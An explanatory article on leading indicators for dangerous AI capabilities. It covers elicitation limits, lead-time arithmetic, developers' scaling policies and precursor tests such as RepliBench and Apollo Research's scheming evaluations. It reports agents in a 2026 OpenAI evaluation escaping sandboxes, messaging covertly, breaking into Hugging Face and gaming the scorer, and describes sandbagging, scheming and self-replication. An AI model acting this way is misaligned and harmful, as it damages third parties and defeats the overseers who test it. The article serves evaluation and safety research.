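# Leading indicators of dangerous AI capabilities

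## Why a dangerous-capability test reports arrival instead of giving warning

A dangerous AI capability is any ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. A leading indicator is a measurement that researchers expect to change before a model acquires such a capability. The term "leading indicator" comes from economics, where forecasters watch figures such as new building permits because construction tends to follow them. Developers and government institutes already test models for dangerous capabilities, but most of their tests show only whether a model has the capability on the day of the test. People who must build safeguards, tighten security or postpone a training run need to know earlier, perhaps by many months.

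### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer starts with pretraining, in which a program adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network can predict an enormous body of text well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. Further training turns the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that takes a series of actions with software tools). In this training, the model learns partly by imitating good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Employees often start using the model around this stage, before the public has heard of it. Finally, the developer releases the model, either through a website and paid access or by publishing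 the weights.

Developers can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, at any point along this path, but they have concentrated on the period just before release, when they must decide which safeguards the public version needs. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, separates tests of capabilities (what a model can do when testers push it to its limit) from tests of propensities (how it tends to behave by default). To test capabilities, testers must remove some protections. OpenAI, for example, runs hacking evaluations without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because a blocked request would conceal what the model can do.

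The test result that matters most for policy is that a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which existing safeguards no longer suffice. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such a level a tripwire and looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. One of his candidates is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a framework that ties particular safeguards to particular thresholds and calls for delay if the safeguards are not ready. These commitments depend on somebody noticing the threshold in time.

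### What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

A model that finds and exploits a security flaw during a test already has that ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The model may do better outside the test, where users can try approaches the evaluators didn't think of.

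A failed test is harder to interpret, because either the model lacks the ability or the testers did not manage to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, which covers prompting, tools and further training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a standard set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better sequence of working steps, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The model therefore already had the ability when it scored 5%.

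A model's failure can be misleading even when its tools are good. The model may be able to learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so narrow failures on the components of a dangerous task are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. It might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes a partial remedy in its guidelines on elicitation. Evaluators start with basic elicitation, study the remaining failures, and treat them differently according to how likely further work is to fix them. This gives an estimate of what the model could do with moderate extra elicitation effort, but its accuracy depends on the evaluators' judgement about which failures are fixable.

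Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. This seems right as a claim about proof, but a model's failure on a test can still be reassuring in two situations. When the concern is misuse by people, the testers need only get more out of the model than attackers could, and they may have advantages such as a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though they think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of that standard. Failure can also be reassuring when a model is so far below the threshold that it fails tests much easier than the dangerous task. Karnofsky, writing in 2024, thought such tests could provide reassurance at the time but might not as models improved. If he is right, failures become less reassuring as models approach the threshold, when a warning would be most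 useful.

### Harm before release

A model must exist before it can pass a test, so the developer already holds the weights by the time it passes, and better elicitation would not change that. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that possession alone creates risk. A thief can steal the weights and run the model without safeguards, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Withdrawing the model from the public or ending internal use does not remove the risk of theft while the weights remain. METR therefore asks developers to test earlier, at a minimum before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

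Some testing has moved in that direction. Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report* (2026), describes a METR exercise on models that were still secret. As part of the exercise, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile model might deploy itself within the company without authorisation.

In July 2026, the harm occurred during an evaluation. OpenAI was running routine tests of hacking ability on several models, including a research model that it did not intend to release. A rule requiring testing before release would never have applied to that model, which did most of the damage. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no open connection to the internet. According to the technical report that OpenAI published that August, agents got out of the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company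 that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get passing marks on tasks that were often impossible.

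Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI, which was running the test, knew that its models were involved. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and its staff found the connection to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended.

The test score would have been a poor guide to any of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, and that the scorer did not check how they had obtained it. An agent could thus have passed without the skill its task was supposed to measure, while showing considerable hacking skill that the scorer did not measure. A pass therefore sets a lower bound on the tested ability only if the testers know how the model passed.

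In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation, and the responders on duty advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI largely concedes this, writing in its technical report that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response and in its public summary that they "should" have. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop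 a run.

The account of the earlier weeks comes mainly from OpenAI, because METR's investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not set out to confirm OpenAI's own report. The models' hacking ability was only one cause of the incident. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions of its public product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A good forecast of the models' skill would not have prevented the incident by itself, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to build a stronger sandbox before the test began.

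### Alert levels, lead time and errors

OpenAI's staff had observations in May, but they apparently had not agreed on an alert level, the value at which an observation would count as a warning. People who plan under uncertainty similarly call the quantity they watch a signpost and the value that starts action a trigger.

Lead time is the time between an indicator reaching its alert level and a model crossing the capability threshold. Suppose evaluators track the share of laboratory troubleshooting questions that new models answer correctly. They set the alert level at 60% and predict that a model will cross the threshold for biological weapons within a year of the alert. If the best score reaches 60% in March and a model crosses the threshold in November, the lead time is eight months. If a model crosses while the best score is still 40%, the result is a miss. If the score reaches 60% and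 no model crosses within the year, the alert was a false alarm. The evaluators need to state the period in advance, because otherwise someone defending the indicator could always say that a model will cross the threshold later.

Keeping this record is harder than the example suggests. Evaluators usually date the crossing by a pass on some test, but the pass may come later than the real crossing, once somebody finds the right tools. The recorded lead time is then too long, and an indicator that fired between the real crossing and the pass would be recorded as a success when it was a miss. A correct warning can also be recorded as a false alarm if nobody manages to elicit the ability.

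### Limit evals and the cheaper tests

Karnofsky proposes setting the threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest evaluation of a capability that someone could in principle run and use for important decisions. In his example, an amateur guided by a model from start to finish attempts a harmless task that is as hard as making such a weapon. Because the task matches the real one in difficulty, a pass means that the model has reached the threshold. Limit evals are too difficult and expensive for developers to repeat for every version of every model. Karnofsky wants them partly as a backstop in case capabilities advance rapidly, and partly as a target for people who design cheaper tests.

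As models improve, they should pass the cheaper tests first. If a cheaper test is well designed, a model that fails it should also fail the limit eval. Once a model passes the cheaper test, the developer no longer has that reassurance. A leading indicator can offer only the time between that point and when some model can pass the limit eval, which the developer can use to prepare.

A proxy task stands in for a dangerous one because it is easier or safer to run. If the dangerous task requires the skill that the proxy measures, a model without that skill cannot do the dangerous task. A model with the skill may still lack other necessary abilities, so a pass on the proxy can be a false alarm. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier *Declare and Justify* (2024) states explicitly that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model can reach the dangerous result by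 a route the evaluators did not foresee, it can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify the assumption of necessity for human misuse, provided that they understand the possible methods as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which may use methods that no human would. Even a necessary skill gives no warning if it appears at the same time as the dangerous capability.

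Researchers have tried several kinds of indicator that might give warning within the interval. Precursors are simpler abilities that seem necessary for the dangerous one and should appear before it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes them as a way to make existing thresholds easier to apply. Researchers can also measure partial success on the dangerous task while a model still fails most of the time, by counting the stages it completes or the rare attempts in which it completes them all. Trends across model size let a developer estimate a larger model's results from those of smaller ones before training it. Trends over time in the results of successive models, such as the length of the tasks they can finish, are used to estimate when models would reach the threshold. Researchers also try to find a developing ability in the network's weights and internal activity before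 it shows in what the model does.

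## How much warning is needed and how to calculate it

An indicator that fires eight months before a model crosses the capability threshold gives enough warning to a developer who needs six months to prepare, and too little to one who needs ten. The developer has to find out that the indicator has fired, work out what it means and put safeguards in place, and all of this uses up lead time. What remains is the usable warning:

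usable warning = lead time − (wait until the next test + time to run and interpret the test + time to decide + time to build safeguards)

If the result is negative, a model will cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The calculation includes the wait for the next test because an indicator can reach its alert level between tests. A developer that tests every 90 days might find out the next day or almost 90 days later. The average delay is about 45 days if the indicator is equally likely to reach that level at any time between tests, but a cautious planner would count all 90.

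### How long the steps take

Running a test is usually the quickest step. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports that members can often compare a new model with an older one through automated tests alone, which takes days. A "bottleneck assessment" is slower. It checks whether a model can remove a particular obstacle that experts think keeps attackers from causing severe harm, for example by guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. For a model approaching a threshold, the Forum estimates that this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model.

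Those two weeks apply when the initial findings are conclusive. If they aren't, testers may consult more experts or simulate much of an attack, for example by having novices attempt a safe version of its main steps with and without the model. The Forum calls such simulations extremely resource intensive but doesn't say how long they take. An alert calls for follow-up, so a developer planning its response should probably allow more than two weeks.

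The wait between tests can be much longer than the tests. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold rule but extended the interval to six months. The company later explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

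This is a trade-off, since a hurried test that misses a capability is worse than a careful one a few weeks later. But the new wording also loosened the schedule. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic "routinely" makes a preliminary check, and runs the full assessment if the check shows a fourfold increase or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that "routinely" sets no deadline, and says a promise of a full assessment at least every six months would be better.

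Public documents contain less information about how long decisions take. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. These are deadlines for publishing, and managers could act faster in an emergency, but a month seems a fair allowance for a decision that several people must examine.

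Building safeguards probably takes longest. In September 2023, Anthropic said it was already preparing its next level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included security strong enough to stop most thieves other than states. Thirteen months later, the security part was still a goal, which Anthropic aimed to meet or nearly meet by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The work had therefore lasted over a year, but this is a poor guide to the minimum time needed, because Anthropic had not yet judged that any of its models required the protections and so had no fixed deadline.

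Suppose a developer allows 90 days for the wait until the next test, 14 for testing, 16 for a decision and 180 for building safeguards, a total of 300 days. The figures for deciding and building are invented, but the breakdown shows which steps are worth shortening. Halving the testing time saves a week, while testing twice as often saves up to 45 days.

### Lead time from a doubling time

To compare these 300 days with the lead time, the developer needs an estimate of how fast the capability is growing. Suppose that it doubles every d days. Starting from the alert level, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) after t days. It reaches the threshold when this factor equals the threshold divided by the alert level. Solving for t gives the lead time:

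lead time = d × log2(threshold / alert level)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between the alert level and the threshold, and d is the number of days each doubling takes. An alert at a quarter of the threshold leaves two doublings. If a developer needs 300 days of lead time and the capability doubles every 200 days, the lead time is 400 days, which is 100 more than needed. If the capability doubles every 90 days, the lead time is 180 days, which is 120 too few. The developer has exactly enough time when the capability doubles every 150 days.

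If the same developer tests every six months instead of every three, it needs up to 390 days of warning, and its margin shrinks from 100 days to ten. With a 90-day doubling time, the six-month wait between tests could use up the whole lead time before anyone sees the alert.

The formula requires a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can finish. It doesn't work for a test score capped at 100%, because a model that scores 60% cannot double it. The doubling time must also stay the same until the model reaches the threshold. Researchers estimate it from past models, but growth may speed up after the alert. If the first doubling takes 200 days and the next takes 100, the lead time falls from 400 days to 300 and the margin disappears. The developer would learn of the speed-up only after it had begun to build its safeguards.

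### Capability that arrives in jumps

The formula is also based on capability rising smoothly, but each new model may be far more capable than the last. The trend line can cross the alert level between two models, when there is no new model to test.

With the same 90-day doubling time, a developer that produces a new model every 360 days makes each one four doublings, or sixteen times, better than the last. If one model is at 20% of the threshold, below the alert level of 25%, the next will be at 320%. The indicator then gives no lead time, instead of the 180 days calculated from the formula, because a single model crosses both the alert level and the threshold.

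The developer might be luckier. If the earlier model was at 5%, the next will be at 80%, which sets off the alert 360 days before a model crosses the threshold. If every position on the scale of doublings is equally likely, the developer gets no warning half the time and 360 days of warning the other half. The average is still the 180 days given by the formula, but that is of little use to a developer who will face this situation once.

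A developer can guarantee that at least one model lands between the alert level and the threshold by keeping each jump between models smaller than that gap. With new models every 120 days, each jump would be about 2.5-fold, well below the fourfold gap. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers who proceed in small, planned increments typically face fewer unexpected jumps.

Testing during training achieves something similar, since an unfinished model can serve as an extra step between two finished ones. But an unfinished model may look less capable than it will become. Anthropic noted in 2023 that such a model may not yet have gone through slow or expensive stages of fine-tuning, and that its performance may not rise in proportion to the computation spent.

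A model can also reach a capability threshold after its last test, because users find better prompts and tools once it is public, often soon after release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later. A testing schedule therefore needs to limit the calendar time between tests as well as the growth in effective compute.

### Anthropic's buffer in effective compute

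Anthropic's 2023 policy tried unusually explicitly to account for jumps in capability. To avoid accidentally training a model past a threshold, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger somewhat early. It aimed for a model that just triggered them to need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level of real concern. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so the tests should trigger before a model used up the sixfold buffer.

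Effective compute is the amount of computation it would have taken to train a model without improvements in technique. If a better algorithm gets the same performance from half the computation, each unit of computation counts as two. Anthropic estimated effective compute by tracking how capabilities grew with scale, for instance by measuring a model's errors in predicting text it had not seen in training.

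Suppose a model would first pass the test at 1 unit of effective compute, which puts the real threshold at 6 units. In the worst case, a developer runs the test just before 1 unit, when the model still fails, and runs it again just before 4 units, when the model passes. Effective compute must then grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach the threshold. Anthropic intended this margin to let training continue safely while the evaluators worked.

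The number of days that gives depends on the speed of training. If the speed is constant and the algorithm doesn't change, going from 4 units to 6 takes half as long as reaching 4 did. If the model reached 4 units after 60 days, the evaluators have 30 days left. That is enough time for a two-week bottleneck assessment but far too little to build safeguards.

Under the policy, if the protections for the next level were not in place, Anthropic would gain the missing time by pausing training, and would study the model. If the model proved close to dangerous, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. But if Anthropic found that the test had triggered too early and the model was not close to posing the risk, it could write new tests and carry on. This last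 provision makes sense, since a false alarm would otherwise stop work needlessly, but it lets the company revise its own alert level when the alert is most inconvenient.

A developer with too little warning can make up the shortfall by pausing development. The developer that was 120 days short could pause for 120 days and finish its safeguards. But this would stop only its own progress. Competitors would continue, and a thief could still steal the weights of a model that is already dangerous.

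Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. The problem seems fundamental, because to know that a test triggers at one-sixth of the dangerous level, a developer must know how much more effective compute would take a model from passing the test to being dangerous, which nobody can measure before a dangerous model exists.

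Instead of setting a fixed number, Anthropic required a case that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for improving a finished model. If it could not make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This keeps some distance between the alert and the threshold, and puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model is safe. However, the distance now depends on the judgement of the people making the case, and outsiders cannot convert it into days.

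Anthropic changed its policy again in 2026. In the July version, it commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. A developer that may not be able to pause needs earlier warning from its indicators to have enough time to prepare.

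### How testing effort affects the delay

The calculation so far assumes that a test always detects when a model has reached the alert level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) drop this assumption in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* and ask how late an imperfect set of tests will detect it.

Bova and colleagues place every dangerous capability on a single scale of severity. The most capable AI system has a true level of danger y, which evaluators cannot see. Evaluators have tests for different levels, and their estimate of y is the highest level at which a test succeeds. The model represents testing effort with a function r, the sensitivity of the tests at each level, which is higher where evaluators have more or better tests. The model also assumes that tests above the true level always fail, which rules out false alarms.

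Now suppose that the system has passed some threshold y*. The evaluators overlook this only if every test between y* and y fails. Cut that range into thin slices of width du. The tests in a slice around level u succeed with a probability of about r(u)du, so they fail with a probability of 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying these together over all the slices gives an exponential, and the chance of having noticed the crossing is:

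P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u)du), with the integral running from y* to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)). The chance is zero at the threshold and rises as the system moves past it, so even good tests are late on average.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. In one scenario the tests are four times as sensitive as in the other. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the weaker ones after 1.5. The weaker tests miss it in just under 10% of cases. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce these results.

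Neglecting the harder tests has a much larger effect. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to write tests for such capable systems, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time. Its average delay nevertheless falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average covers only detected crossings and many of the late detections have become misses. An indicator's average lead time can be misleading for the same reason if it leaves out the misses.

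The model describes the delay after a threshold, which can also be an alert level. An alert level two units below the dangerous level gives two time steps of lead. With a sensitivity of 2, evaluators have a 98% chance (1 − exp(−4)) of noticing that the alert level has been crossed before capabilities reach the dangerous level. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance falls to 63% (1 − exp(−1)), so more than a third of warnings come too late or never. A lower alert level helps weaker tests too, if they are sensitive at that level.

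Bova and colleagues also recommend splitting a limited budget between tests for dangers near the level last observed and tests at the dangerous threshold. If evaluators run only the first kind, their estimate falls further behind as systems improve. If they run only the second, they can't see systems approaching the threshold and may have no safeguards ready when one reaches it. Bova and colleagues warn against delay, because evaluators who start late have less time to build the tests and know less about the trend.

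Bova and colleagues focus less on testing frequency than on testing effort. They argue that an evaluator who samples few jumps in capability may be surprised by a sudden rise in danger, but their simulations do not vary the testing interval. Anyone calculating how much warning is needed has to add that interval separately, as a wait before each chance to detect anything.

The numbers are illustrative, and sensitivity proved difficult to estimate from real evaluations. The derivation also assumes, probably too optimistically, that the failure of the harder tests gives no information about whether an easier one will succeed. Project Naptime's results with GPT-4 Turbo suggest that a single shortcoming in the testers' method can make many tests fail together. Adding more tests with the same shortcoming would help very little.

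### Setting the alert by working back from the response

People who plan flood defences face a similar problem, because a new barrier takes decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners identify the conditions under which the present defences will no longer be adequate, then count back the time needed to replace them to find when work must start.

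In a hypothetical case, a barrier can cope with up to 100 centimetres of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. To be safe against a rise of one centimetre a year, planners must set the alert level no higher than 70 centimetres, because the sea could rise another 30 centimetres before the replacement is ready.

For a capability that doubles every d days, the same reasoning turns the lead-time formula round:

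alert level = threshold / 2^(response time / d)

With a response time of 300 days and a doubling time of 200 days, the alert should be set at about 35% of the threshold. With a doubling time of 90 days, it should be set at about 10%. The alert at 25% was therefore lower than necessary for the 200-day doubling time and far too high for the 90-day one.

The comparison with the sea is weaker than it looks from the formulas. Engineers can read the water level from a gauge and know the height of their barrier, whereas AI evaluators depend on elicitation to estimate the current capability and on expert judgement to set the threshold. Errors about speed also matter more for AI. If the sea rises twice as fast as expected, planners need twice the margin, 60 centimetres instead of 30. But if a capability doubles in half the expected time, the required ratio between threshold and alert level is squared,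 so a developer who needed an alert at a third of the threshold now needs one at a ninth.

Lowering the alert that far makes false alarms more likely. It may also be impossible with the same test, because a model at a tenth of the threshold and a model at a hundredth may both score close to zero on the dangerous task. To tell them apart, evaluators need to measure a simpler ability that is already improving at that stage.

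## Precursor subskills

Precursors are the simpler abilities that a dangerous capability requires. How much warning they give depends on which ones evaluators pick and how they test them.

### From a route to harm to a list of tests

Evaluators find precursors by working backwards from a harm. They describe a way a model could cause it, list the skills this requires, and write a test for each skill. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) took the idea from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how an initial fault could lead to an accident. The paper calls these skills "but for" skills, because the harmful action would be impossible but for them. In its example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks. This takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work, which both depend on good hand-eye coordination. Before any of that,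 the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool.

Some precursor skills are much better warnings than others. A bank has more reason to worry about a stranger who has recently learned to open vault locks than about one who can use a screwdriver, since most people can use a screwdriver and will never rob a bank. Pistillo and Stix therefore sort precursors into zones by how close they are to the dangerous capability.

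One example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. The most basic precursors are a model's abilities to reason about itself and to achieve goals at all. At the next stage, the model can reason that other people can affect it and that their oversight might constrain it. It can then work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them, so it would need to evade or weaken their oversight. After that, it can act covertly and lie about its goals or skills during tests, first under ordinary oversight and later under strong oversight. This order is logical because a model cannot, for instance, see a need to undermine oversight until it can reason that others have some power over it.

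Pistillo and Stix want developers to notify government AI institutes when they first detect a precursor, before releasing the model. Each zone would then work as an alert level, with tighter handling of the information as models get closer to the dangerous capability. But a developer who knows that a model has entered a zone still can't tell whether that capability is two years away or two months. Pistillo and Stix also offer their scheming list as an illustration, not as a finding about the order in which models acquire these skills.

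Developers had already drawn up their own, rougher lists. Anthropic named eight precursors of the ability to act autonomously, including self-replication, resisting shutdown and deceiving people. OpenAI named seven, including some of the same ones as well as self-improvement and an understanding of programming. Google DeepMind named only acquiring resources and sustaining additional copies of the model. The same model could therefore trigger an alert at one company but not at another.

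Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, suggests that a standards body should agree on one list of precursor subskills for everyone. He acknowledges that researchers may not understand AI capabilities well enough to write a complete list, and that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe. He also notes that the list would need frequent revision, while the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard. He therefore proposes starting with the items on which people agree, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and leaving the formal standard for later. That would be quicker, but experts will probably find it easiest to agree on the most basic skills, which give the vaguest warnings.

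### Testing the parts of self-replication

RepliBench (2025) turns a list of precursor subskills into tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, built it to track whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running. The tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there, and keeping access so that the copy persists. Some tasks require a model to buy computing time from a cloud provider or get past financial services' identity checks.

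The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports later results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The average hides differences between stages. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were strongest at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and maintain their access. The tasks were simplified versions of the real ones. Outside a test, a model would have to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing, which the institute considered unlikely at the time. It had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

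The subskills improved while the full capability remained out of reach. Nobody can count this rise as a correct warning or a false alarm, because the institute set no alert level in the report and said that readers should not treat it as a forecast. But the results show that tests of subskills can detect years of progress during which a test of the complete task might have shown very little.

### Why the whole can rise faster than the parts

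The skills on a precursor list are meant to be necessary for the dangerous task, but a model that has them all may still fail because the evaluators left something out or because the model cannot combine the skills. The UK AI Security Institute observed the second problem in a biological design task, where models could find the components in online databases but struggled to combine them into a correct design.

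In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI evaluations, accepted that tests of separate subtasks are useful for telling weak models apart. But it wanted high scores to require a model to identify the subtasks itself, work out how they relate and chain them together without supervision.

The arithmetic of chaining explains why a dangerous capability can seem to arrive suddenly. Suppose a task has six steps, the model must complete all of them, and success on one step doesn't affect its chances on the others. The probability of completing the task is the product of the six separate probabilities:

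P(whole task) = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5 × p6

If the model is equally good at every step, this gives:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

If a task has six independent steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 60% to 90% makes it about eleven times as likely to finish the task (1.5^6 ≈ 11.4). At 60%, the model would fail the whole task about 19 times out of 20, and an evaluator who tested only the whole task might conclude that the model was far from being able to do it. Testing the steps separately would show that the model already succeeds at each one more than half the time.

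Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to set an alert level. If the capability threshold is a 50% chance of completing the whole task, the success rate on each of the six steps must reach about 89%, the sixth root of one half. Suppose models gain ten percentage points on every step every four months. An alert at 60% then comes nearly a year before the threshold. If the task has only three steps, each needs to reach just 79%, and the same alert comes less than eight months before. Evaluators therefore need a good estimate of the number of difficult steps, which is hard to get for a task that no model has completed.

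When a model's skills are uneven, its weakest necessary skill is a better indicator than its average. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on each of the first five steps of a task and 5% of the time on the sixth has an average of 80%, but if the steps are independent, it completes the whole task only about 4% of the time. If the next model raises the weak step to 95%, success on the whole task rises to 74%. The RepliBench results show a somewhat similar pattern, with strong early stages and weak later ones, but multiplying those scores wouldn't give a reliable estimate of overall success, since they come from simplified tasks and the stages may not be independent.

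Independence between steps is a strong assumption, because steps often fail for the same reason, such as a model losing track of what it was doing. In the extreme case, a model that scores 60% on each of six steps might complete all six in the same 60% of attempts and none in the rest. Its chance of finishing would then be 60%, and an evaluator who multiplied the six scores to get about 5% would badly underestimate the danger.

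Retries have a similar effect. If a model can attempt each step twice, its chance of completing a step rises from 60% to 84%, and its chance of completing all six rises from 5% to 35%, without any improvement in the model. With three attempts per step, the chance of completing all six is 67%. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. A program that crashes can be run again, but a model may not get another chance if a cloud provider catches it using a false identity.

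### When the precursor gives no warning

Precursor testing requires a gap between the appearance of the simpler ability and the dangerous one, and Barnett and Thiergart describe three possibilities. Developers hope that a model will show the precursor long before it becomes dangerous, and that evaluators will find it in time to prepare safeguards. But the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, so that a model fails the precursor test on one occasion and already has the dangerous capability on the next. Both abilities may also appear together, leaving no gap to detect.

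Developers can deal with a short gap by testing more often or making smaller jumps between models, but neither helps when there is no gap. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that there could be no gap if a common cause produces both abilities. For example, a new training method might make models much better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, which could improve every subskill at once and also enable the model to chain them together. Better elicitation can have the same effect on an existing model.

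If a skill is truly necessary for a dangerous capability, no model can have the capability without it. A precursor test can therefore miss a dangerous model only if the skill was not really necessary or the test failed to detect it. Both errors are possible, because evaluators have only a test of the skill and a guess about the route to the capability. Even a necessary skill may appear at the same time as the capability, so necessity does not guarantee any lead time.

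Testing for precursor subskills requires guessing which route a model would take to cause harm, and that guess is often a weak point. A model that takes a different route may not need the tested skill, just as a thief who bribes a guard does not need to pick the lock on the vault. Evaluators can test skills that every known route requires, or they can give each route its own set of tests and raise the alert when a model passes any complete set. Neither method covers a route that nobody has thought of. In cases of misuse, the model may not need every skill, because a person can supply the missing ones. An experienced biologist, for example, might need help with only one difficult step.

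A test can also be harder than the real task. A model might reason well about other people's knowledge when the situation calls for it, but score zero on a test that requires it to notice an obscure clue first. Evaluators can also miss a dangerous skill by demanding too much reliability. If an attacker who can retry needs a step to work only 60% of the time, the model may be useful to the attacker before it reaches an alert level of 90% on that step. The test has to be no harder than the real use of the skill, and the alert level has to be lower than the reliability that the dangerous task requires.

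### Apollo Research's back-test

Few evaluators have published data on how often these problems arise. One exception is Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and employs Pistillo and Stix. It built tests for two precursors to scheming in May 2024 and released tests of scheming itself in December 2024. It then checked whether the precursor tests would have given a warning, and reported the result in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025).

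The first precursor was self-reasoning, a model's ability to reason about itself while carrying out a task. In one test the model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambled the word whenever the model produced it. To succeed, the model had to notice the filter and change its settings. The other precursor was applied theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In one test the model organised a gender reveal party and had to keep a doctor's email from spoiling the surprise for the user.

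In the scheming tests, evaluators gave the model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something different. They then checked whether it used deception or subversion to pursue the goal it was given, for example by copying itself to another computer.

Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints they included. In the easy version of the email test, the model was told about the filter and where to find the list of blocked words, while the hard version included no hints. Apollo Research ran each of 22 models 100 times on every evaluation and recorded how often they succeeded.

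The paper first checked whether the difficulty levels worked as intended. Between the easy and medium versions of the precursor tests, scores fell as expected in 75.9% of cases and rose in 8.3%. For the scheming tests, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. Between medium and hard, many more scores stayed the same, because many models had already dropped to zero. A test on which most models score zero cannot rank them, so this was an early sign that the hard versions would make poor indicators.

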